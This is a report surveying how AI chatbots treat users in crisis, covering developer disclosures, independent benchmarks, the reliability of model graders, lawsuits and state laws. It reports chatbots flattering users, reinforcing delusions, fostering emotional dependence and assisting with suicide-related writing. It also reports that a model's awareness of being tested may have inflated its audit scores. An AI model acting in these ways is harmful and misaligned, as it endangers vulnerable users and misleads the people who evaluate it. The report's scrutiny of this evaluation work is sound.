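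In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The 43% covers the whole audit, not just sycophancy. But a model that suspects a test may be firmer with a simulated delusional user than with a real one, so a good sycophancy score may partly reflect its ability to recognize the auditor.

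### The disclosures compared

Outsiders can run Petri on a model even if its developer publishes no wellbeing results. In one comparison with models including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview performed best or close to best on measures that included sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has also compared companies' models. Such tests show how a finished model behaves, but not who wrote its developer's criteria or whether a grader influenced its training.

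The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI on those questions. It does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Character.AI, which may also have made disclosures.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model grade sycophancy? | Yes, in the automated audit and Petri | Probably; OpenAI published scores, but the grader is not disclosed |
| Does a model grade responses to delusion? | Yes, in the audit, Petri and the disempowerment study | Yes, in the mental health tests |
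| Does a model grade dependence? | Yes, in the disempowerment study | Yes, in the emotional reliance tests and in live traffic |
| Who wrote the criteria? | Anthropic's researchers for Petri and the disempowerment study | OpenAI staff, with advice from clinicians on mental health and emotional reliance |
| Can outsiders read the criteria? | Yes, for Petri and the disempowerment study | Yes, for MentalHealthBench; no, for the taxonomies |
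| Do the grader's scores feed training? | Not disclosed in the December 2025 report | Yes, for sycophancy in GPT-5; not disclosed for emotional reliance |
| How well does the grader agree with people? | Over 95% within one of four levels in the disempowerment study; spot checks in the audit | Not disclosed for sycophancy |
| Which results are public? | Rates for suicide and self-harm; relative scores for sycophancy and delusion; estimated rates in live conversations | Scores by model for sycophancy (GPT-5 only), mental health and emotional reliance; estimated rates in live conversations |

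## What independent tests found

In 2026 several groups outside the AI companies published large tests of how chatbots treat people in distress. The groups that compared old models with new ones mostly found the new ones much better at handling an obvious crisis, such as a user writing that she wants to die. The groups learned less about emotional reliance because most of the tests barely measure it.

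### Transluce's comparison of old and new models

Transluce published the broadest comparison on 31 August. It created 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had them talk to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and four other developers. This produced more than 50,000 conversations of about 20 messages each. Model graders scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half are behaviors whose effects clinicians understand well, and the rest are less clear-cut ones that Transluce identified during the work.

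The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models varied so much that a model's release date is a poor guide to its safety. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The user profiles in the test were more difficult than real users are on average, so the percentages don't show how often these responses occur in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more reliable because each one was tested with the same profiles.

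Many of the remaining failures began when a user asked for help with a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Often the same reply urged the user to seek support and then supplied the story, so a grader that only looked for a hotline number would pass it. Transluce calls this a gray area because many people write fiction about suicide for ordinary reasons, and a chatbot that refused every such request would fail them.

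*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages from real transcripts of people who had reported psychological harm, rather than on simulated users, and its results were less encouraging. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, and harmful replies became much more common when models received more of the earlier conversation. The two findings may be compatible, because a simulated conversation starts fresh, whereas with a real transcript the new model has to continue from an older chatbot's replies, as in OpenAI's tests on saved conversations. Newer models could therefore be better at avoiding a spiral than at getting somebody out of one.

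### Developer access and the consumer app

Outside testers usually reach a model through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. Most people use an app, where the company adds its own system prompt, memory and safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns, found that researchers almost never test the apps. Developers can therefore respond to bad results by saying that the app might have done better. OpenAI attaches the same caveat to its own tests with simulated users.

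OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how the APIs differ from the apps. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. It could not make this comparison for GPT-4o and the other older models because they were no longer available in the apps, so their scores of 69% to 82% may not reflect what people experienced in 2025.

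OpenAI and Anthropic also scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the chats, to help make its simulated users more realistic. Outsiders can't check the original chats, so they have to trust the companies' summaries. But Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with the three companies and a detailed disclosure of the conditions it worked under. OpenAI has published far less about the terms of its expert council.

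### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

Some tests specify in more detail what a good reply should contain. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. A language model drafted a rubric for each conversation, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. A model's score is the share of the rubric's points that its final reply earns, according to a majority vote of three model graders.

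The best of 25 models earned 88.4% of the points, and the median model earned 71.4%. Results differed greatly by the type of criterion.

| Criteria met in DistressBench | Median model | Best model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifies the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
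| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Gives safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm and worse at giving active help. Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinician's criteria on resources 35.3% of the time. It failed to offer any route to human help in only 5.5% of those cases, or about 2% of all conversations where it had fully recognized the crisis. The headline of TIME's article on the study, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), is stronger than these findings. The low score for disclaimers is debatable, since a developer may leave them out on purpose after users complain of preachiness.

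The top three models all belong to Meta's Muse family. Meta also owns one of the three graders, Llama 4 Maverick, and agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale AI. These ties could have biased the results, but Rein and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from a panel with none of the same graders, and Llama 4 Maverick came last, meeting only 20.2% of the criteria for identifying a crisis. Apparently a model that rarely identifies a crisis can still be useful for checking whether another model's reply identified one.

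Another test, VERA-MH, was developed by Spring Health, a mental health company, and covers only suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) compares the test's graders with clinicians. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health read 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three reading each one. They faulted a chatbot for missing the risk entirely in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53% they judged its behavior potentially harmful because it had not established whether the user was suicidal or in immediate danger. VERA-MH requires a chatbot to ask at least one direct question about this when a user shows signs of risk.

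To test six leading models, the Seattle company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk", the worst of five levels, in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

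In this test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and people scored the replies.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
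| Gave any resource, including a general medical one | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in replies mentioning hotlines is less likely to be chance, particularly on depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. Before the launch, ChatGPT asked a question in almost every reply to these prompts, often to check on the teenager's immediate safety, but afterward it did so in only 13%.

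The teen settings may not have caused this decline. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, and OpenAI did introduce GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6 Astra in September. Sol had done significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced in OpenAI's own test, so the new model may account for part of the decline.

The rating also depends on the institute's strict standard, which requires a crisis resource in at least 95% of the replies that call for one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests, and clinical reviewers judged much of what it wrote to be sound. None of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to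 27 of them.

OpenAI disputed part of the finding on parental alerts. It told the institute that alerts can work only after the parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the accounts that produced no alert had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer, so the requirement explains only some of the failures.

### Which tests measure emotional reliance

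A chatbot can pass a test of how it handles suicide risk and still encourage a lonely person to depend on it. The tests differ in how thoroughly they check for this.

| Test | Usual length | Coverage of emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | About 20 messages | Focuses on users in crisis |
| DistressBench | One or three user messages | None of the seven scored qualities; labels on 20 extra conversations |
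| VERA-MH | Up to 20 turns | One criterion, on encouraging reliance on AI over human help |
| Common Sense Media | Single prompts and longer chats | Prompts in which a teenager treats ChatGPT as a friend or partner |
| SIM-VAIL | Up to 10 turns | Users who seek dependence, and a score for inviting it |
| ImpactBench | Several turns | Related subjects such as relationships and agency |

SIM-VAIL covers reliance most directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is built on Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, including emotional dependence, approval for a risky plan and praise for an extreme state of mind. This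 makes 30 simulated users. A Claude model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. It tried to draw out a harmful reply and stopped when it classified the attempt as successful, or after ten turns. Model graders scored 13 aspects of the chatbot's behavior from 1 to 10.

Users with psychosis or mania got the most concerning replies. Seeking dependence was one of the most likely of the six aims to draw such replies, and the scores rose earlier and more steeply than for most other aims. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got the safest replies, but less so if they sought dependence. Newer models again did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the 2026 changes helped.

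Weilnhammer and colleagues also looked at which faults occurred together. A chatbot with one fault tended to have the others, and this general pattern accounted for 62% of the variation. A second, much weaker pattern separated problems in the relationship, such as dependence and repeated reassurance, from stigma and overt harm to other people. The researchers warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce overt harm could increase dependence. Their data are consistent with that trade-off but don't demonstrate it.

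Common Sense Media found little change in how ChatGPT talked to teenagers about its relationship with them. Testers sent 168 prompts on social and developmental subjects from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT firmly refused explicit romance. But when a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it acknowledged their concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave that answer before and after the launch, even though OpenAI had updated its rules for teenagers to discourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when a stranger or a brother posed the risk, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

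ImpactBench, which appeared in October 2026, is much broader. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues assembled 809 metrics from 26 existing benchmarks and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, or six per metric for each model. The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable one in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful.

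Emotional dependence is one of the harms that motivated the benchmark, but the headline results don't include a separate score for it. Chatbots were often good at emotional support but weak at supporting users' own learning and agency. Chatbots that comfort people but do too much for them could foster dependence, though the weakest area was learning, where a typical fault is completing a student's task, which doesn't necessarily make the student emotionally attached to the chatbot.

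### Slow harm and short tests

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests are badly suited to detecting the harm clinicians worry about. A person can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become preoccupied with a chatbot without ever receiving a reply that looks unsafe. A test that grades only the last reply misses when the harm began and how it built up. Even a test with several turns may be too short, because the harm can develop over hundreds of exchanges across days or weeks.

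The chat logs of the 19 people who reported psychological harm average about 20,600 messages per person, while a ten-turn test has 20 messages.

SIM-VAIL addresses part of this criticism by scoring every turn. Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users in a manic or psychotic state. Some conversations worsened gradually, others became concerning early and stayed that way, and in some the chatbot recovered. Grading only the last reply would give a chatbot that recovered the same result as one that was safe throughout.

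Weilnhammer and colleagues then tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took 482 conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were safer for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Softening the user's message just before the bad reply had about four times as large an effect on the reply that followed, relative to the variation between conversations. So the rise in risk may come more from what the simulated user kept writing than from the chatbot's earlier mistakes. Unlike a lonely person, the simulated user had instructions to push for a failure, and the University of Oxford cautions against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

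Scoring each turn is difficult because clinicians often disagree about single turns. In SIM-VAIL, two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to label individual turns and found the labels too unreliable to use. The researchers graded only the final reply, reasoning that a criterion met in an earlier turn no longer helps the user. A model could therefore lose points if it gave a hotline number in its first reply but didn't repeat it in its third and final one.

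DistressBench also includes 20 much longer conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to make one small Gemini model fail. The testers recorded sycophancy in 15 of them and emotional dependency in 10. Because the testers sought out failures in only one model, these counts don't measure how common either problem is. They do show that longer conversations can bring out emotional dependency, which DistressBench's main test doesn't score.

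Longer conversations would not resolve the other objection from Morrin and colleagues, that a transcript doesn't reveal a person's state of mind. A calm person and someone close to a breakdown can write the same sentence. Morrin and colleagues propose asking real participants after a conversation how certain they are of a belief and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behavior. They also want patients to be able to donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT came closer to this than any simulation because it followed people, but it ended before developers made the safety changes that these tests examine.

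### How far to trust the graders

Apart from Common Sense Media's, the main tests rely on model graders, as the developers do. The published results for three of these tests include enough data to compare how well the graders agree with experts and how well the experts agree with one another. Each row uses a different statistic, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test and statistic | Grader and experts | Experts with one another |
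|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DistressBench, Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| SIM-VAIL, correlation for single exchanges | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The graders did at least as well as another expert would have, though the test methods favored them somewhat. VERA-MH compared its grader with the clinicians' consensus, which evens out individual mistakes, and Scale AI chose the best of 455 possible panels. When Rein and colleagues tested the chosen panel on conversations they had not used to select it, agreement fell only slightly, to 0.726.

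The SIM-VAIL figure is the least reassuring, despite the words "clinically validated" in the paper's title. A correlation of 0.49 means the grader's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the clinicians' ratings. The 27 clinicians were doctors recruited online. Of the ten who named a specialty, six were general practitioners, one was an anesthesiologist and none was a psychiatrist. One of the study's psychiatrists agreed with the grader more closely when he rated whole conversations, but he had helped write the user profiles. The clinicians' ratings were part of product development at Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

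Average agreement can also hide the most serious errors. In VERA-MH, 106 of the clinicians' consensus ratings indicated a high potential for harm, and the four graders that Bentley tested each missed between 16 and 24 of them. A developer that used such a grader to approve a model would miss roughly one in five serious faults.

The outside graders also come from the same families of models as the chatbots they score. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and scored individual turns, and it also got the best result among the chatbots tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for favoritism and found that graders were more lenient toward their own replies. Favoritism is unlikely to explain the overall results, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rescored every conversation and its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.91. But agreement between two language models can't rule out a fault they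 share, such as mistaking a possessive reply for a warm one.

Outside tests are good evidence that chatbots have improved at handling obvious crises, where a grader can look for a hotline number or a refusal to give instructions. They are weaker evidence on dependence, which is harder to recognize and clinicians have seldom checked separately. SIM-VAIL's transcripts are public, and 135 of them involve users who sought dependence. A few psychiatrists could read them all within days and see what the graders missed.

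## How former staff, journalists, courts and lawmakers judged the claims

Outside testers could examine ChatGPT's replies, but only OpenAI could check the claims its October 2025 announcement made about live conversations. The company's critics mostly argued that it had published too little for anyone else to judge those claims.

### The demand for comparable figures

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded in a New York Times op-ed the same week. In DT Next's abridged version, *Moral hazard*, he called the estimates of psychosis and suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT users a small step. He argued that without earlier figures, nobody could tell whether things had improved. He wanted OpenAI to report on mental health regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other kinds of safety data. His distrust came partly from the sycophantic update of April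 2025, which OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, although Adler estimated that a test would have cost less than $10 in computing.

Writing for Georgetown Law (2025), three former US consumer protection officials made a similar case. They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, committed to regular updates, or explained why it measured psychosis but not drug addiction. OpenAI had also warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". The officials suspected that clinicians had evaluated only finished models. They may have been wrong, since some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies, which a developer can use in training.

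OpenAI has largely kept its October promise to test new models for emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies, which meets some of the critics' demands.

| What the critics wanted | What OpenAI had published by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports on a regular schedule | Test scores with most new default models, on no fixed schedule |
| Figures that are comparable over time | Older models retested within a system card, but few scores comparable between cards |
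| The share of users in distress or attached to ChatGPT | The estimates of October 2025 |
| The same shares before the safety changes | No known figures |
| Independent audits | Plans for four outside organizations to work inside the company |

In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) estimated that 1.35 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. It still had to use the October 2025 figure of 0.15% of users, which it multiplied by a newer count of 900 million weekly users.

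OpenAI can produce better figures. Its technical paper on a forecasting method gave the actual rate of undesired replies on emotional reliance for two successive models, and the newer one did much worse. That comparison is close to what Adler asked for, and it is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. But few parents or lawmakers would look for it in a technical paper.

Adler's request for historical figures on users also has a weakness, because the share of users who show signs of psychosis depends on who uses ChatGPT as well as on how it behaves. If 500,000 users showed such signs every week while the total audience grew from 500 million to 800 million, the share would drop from 0.10% to about 0.06% without any improvement in the chatbot. The rate of bad replies in conversations with distressed users would be a better measure of progress, provided that OpenAI kept the same grader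 and definitions, or ran the old and new versions side by side for a while.

### A model reply that asks for a compliment

OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AIs to people ends by asking what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better. The journalist Casey Newton printed the whole reply in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and wrote that if he wanted to reduce someone's dependence on him, he probably wouldn't begin by asking what they liked about him. Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

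OpenAI does not appear to have responded to this criticism. If the reply's ending is a mistake, the problem is in the standard the grader applies, because OpenAI chose the reply as an example of what it wants. A more accurate grader would not fix that.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Newton that a button that contacts someone might help a distressed user more than a phone number, and that memory of past conversations could improve ChatGPT's replies. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced similar features, Trusted Contact and safety summaries, which address acute danger but not dependence.

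Newton welcomed the publication of the figures and hoped for an update within six months to a year. He was more doubtful about OpenAI's incentives, because the company was trying to make some distressed users less dependent on ChatGPT and, at the same time, everyone more dependent on its products for work, entertainment and browsing. He cited an experiment in which Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which had been modified to be less agreeable. People who received sycophantic replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies more highly, which gives developers a reason to keep it flattering.

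That October, the Guardian gave the updated ChatGPT several prompts that hinted at suicidal thoughts, including one that mentioned losing a job and asked about high places. ChatGPT sometimes provided the requested information along with a sympathetic message, and the experts the newspaper consulted doubted that the problem was solved.

A handful of prompts can show that a fault still exists, but not how common it is. Suppose the old model failed on 80% of prompts like these and the new one on 28%, which matches the 65% reduction OpenAI reported for self-harm in live traffic. A reporter who tried five prompts on the new model would still have an 81% chance of seeing at least one failure. If two of the five replies were bad, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The Guardian's test is better evidence against Altman's statement, two weeks earlier, that OpenAI had been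 able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" than against the reported reduction, because one easily found failure makes that statement sound premature.

### The weight of engagement

Hill and Valentino-DeVries raised the question of motive in their investigation for the Times. They reported that in early 2023 Nick Turley's product team hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial with colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about traffic. Two years later, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' objections, partly because of the rate at which users returned.

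OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks repeat visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That fairly describes most users. But the return rate counts a person who needs help with a spreadsheet every morning the same as one who can't sleep without talking to the chatbot. A company that uses this measure also needs one that distinguishes between these users, and OpenAI's release process had none in April 2025.

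The reporters spoke to some employees with the company's approval and to others anonymously, so their account of how the decision was made is probably the best available. It does not show that anyone released the update knowing it would hurt people. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was thinking of 2020, when many people fell in love with chatbots on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Krueger tested the underlying model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her account is evidence that OpenAI knew about the general danger, but not that it knew this update was dangerous.

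### Clinicians' assessments

The same article included praise for GPT-5 from Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who directs a lab at Stanford and had helped compare the model with GPT-4o. She found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, rather than just suggesting a hotline. She called these recommendations "just truly beautifully done", but said the model did not notice harmful patterns building up over a long conversation. Wong answered that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

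The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Clinicians and researchers thus saw the clearest gains in handling crises and the least progress on dependence, which is consistent with later outside tests.

A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times had already called OpenAI's August 2025 admission that ChatGPT could miss signs of delusion and dependency "surprising and encouraging news." The author was also pleased that mental health professionals would have a larger role. The author was judging OpenAI's promises, since the company had not yet published results for its October update.

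A year later, clinicians wanted chatbots to do more than give safer replies. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that chatbots don't connect people at risk with the right help. Someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. NPR described Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry for months without telling her human therapist that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she called. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is trained to recognize warning signs, refuse harmful requests and point users to trusted people and local crisis services. Rottenberg died in February 2025, before any of the changes, so her case can't show whether they work.

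### The private lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing and weakened its self-harm guardrails to keep users engaged, according to Platformer. They also alleged that it had instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed self-harm. Company documents could show fairly easily whether OpenAI gave that instruction, but its motive would be harder to prove. In its court filing, OpenAI called Adam's death "tragic" but denied responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

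Seven more parties sued in November 2025, with claims that included wrongful death and negligence, according to PolitiFact. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter with the supposed mathematical discovery, is among those suing. In his amended complaint, published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), he accuses OpenAI and Altman of deliberately cutting short safety testing and of designing ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Jacob Irwin's complaint, also on the project's website, contains the same accusations in nearly the same words. Irwin came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities.

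Courts have grouped many of these cases into a single coordinated proceeding in California (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join that proceeding.

### The states' lawsuits

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs. A month later, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind brought by a state.

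Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, mainly under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to draw users into ever longer conversations, which supply training data and sell subscriptions. It cites Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly told to upgrade to a paid plan to develop his theory. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of April 2025 to a mistake in how it combined reward signals. Even if both sides agreed on what ChatGPT wrote, they could still dispute whether OpenAI intended the sycophancy.

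Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is the right answer to many questions, so the ratio alone doesn't measure sycophancy. Florida also points out that people who spent more time with ChatGPT in the MIT trial were lonelier, although that trial could not separate cause from effect.

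Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 to the day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Even if this is true, more time might not have prevented the sycophancy of 2025, which came from later updates. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and plaintiffs would probably do better to stress that than the shortened testing.

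On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the complaints, the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. The states also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and cite whistleblowers' warnings.

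OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It listed parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers. This response addressed the claims about children, but not the claim that OpenAI used sycophancy to make users dependent. Later that month, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported a further suit by Texas without describing its claims.

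The plaintiffs still have to prove all of these allegations, and courts may never rule on some of them. The states are following an approach that won $942 million from Meta in a case that ended in a settlement.

### Grader scores as evidence

Florida relies on news reports, academic studies and former employees for its factual allegations. It does not cite OpenAI's scores for sycophancy, mental health or emotional reliance, even though OpenAI had published most of them months earlier.

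Florida cites one analysis that used model graders. Adler ran classifiers from OpenAI's study with MIT on a sample of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. They labeled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as agreeing with Brooks and 91% as flattering him. However, OpenAI and MIT had checked those classifiers against only small sets of examples. Without the same measurement for ordinary users, a court also can't tell how unusual Brooks's conversation was.

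In August 2025, OpenAI claimed "meaningful improvements" on emotional reliance, but it later published poor scores in that area for that month's version of GPT-5. A plaintiff could use those scores to challenge the claim. OpenAI could answer that it built the tests later and that the model may still have been better than GPT-4o. In a deception case, a court would want to know what OpenAI's tests showed when it made the claim.

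The later improvements may matter less in court than in public debate. American courts often refuse to treat a safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was at fault, because doing so would discourage companies from fixing their products. California makes an exception for strict product liability, where the plaintiff does not have to prove negligence. In any case, a high score for the October 2025 model is weak evidence about the version Adam Raine used in April.

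Internal results from before the harm would be much more informative. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for related information on how it keeps users engaged and on model sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The public may not see what OpenAI hands over unless it becomes evidence in a case.

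### What the law requires developers to measure

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, comes closest to requiring the kind of report Adler wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, but exempts some, such as customer service bots. The law probably covers ChatGPT, though OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

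As enacted, the law requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, to refer users at risk to crisis services, and to publish details of the protocol. From July 2027 the operator must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing its protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous year. The operator must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation.

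A developer's own model grader could probably satisfy that last requirement, because the law does not define evidence-based methods or require the outside audit that was in an earlier draft of the bill. A developer would have the strongest case if it could show that its grader agrees with clinicians and report how many people at risk the grader misses. OpenAI has not published those error rates for its live-traffic classifiers.

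Readers might learn little about a chatbot's safety even from an accurate report of its crisis referrals. Suppose that 100,000 conversations a year call for a referral, and that the chatbot detects 60% of them one year and 90% the next. Its referrals would rise from 60,000 to 90,000 because it had become better at detecting danger, but a reader could easily conclude that it had become more dangerous. More false alarms would also raise the number.

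The law also does not require developers to report the measurements critics most wanted, such as how often a chatbot flatters users, validates delusions or encourages dependence. New York's law on AI companions similarly requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that users aren't talking to a person, but it does not require developers to publish rates. California's separate law on frontier AI, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risks. These laws therefore leave OpenAI largely free to change or drop its tests for emotional reliance.

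The former officials at Georgetown Law wanted to go much further, with audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review, sycophancy results before each release, and a named executive responsible for the problem. They doubted that companies would adopt these measures voluntarily, because some would conflict with how the companies make money. One proposed audit would check training data for anything that rewards agreement or flattery. An auditor doing this might have questioned the thumbs signal before OpenAI released the April 2025 update, whereas a yearly count of crisis referrals would not have revealed it.
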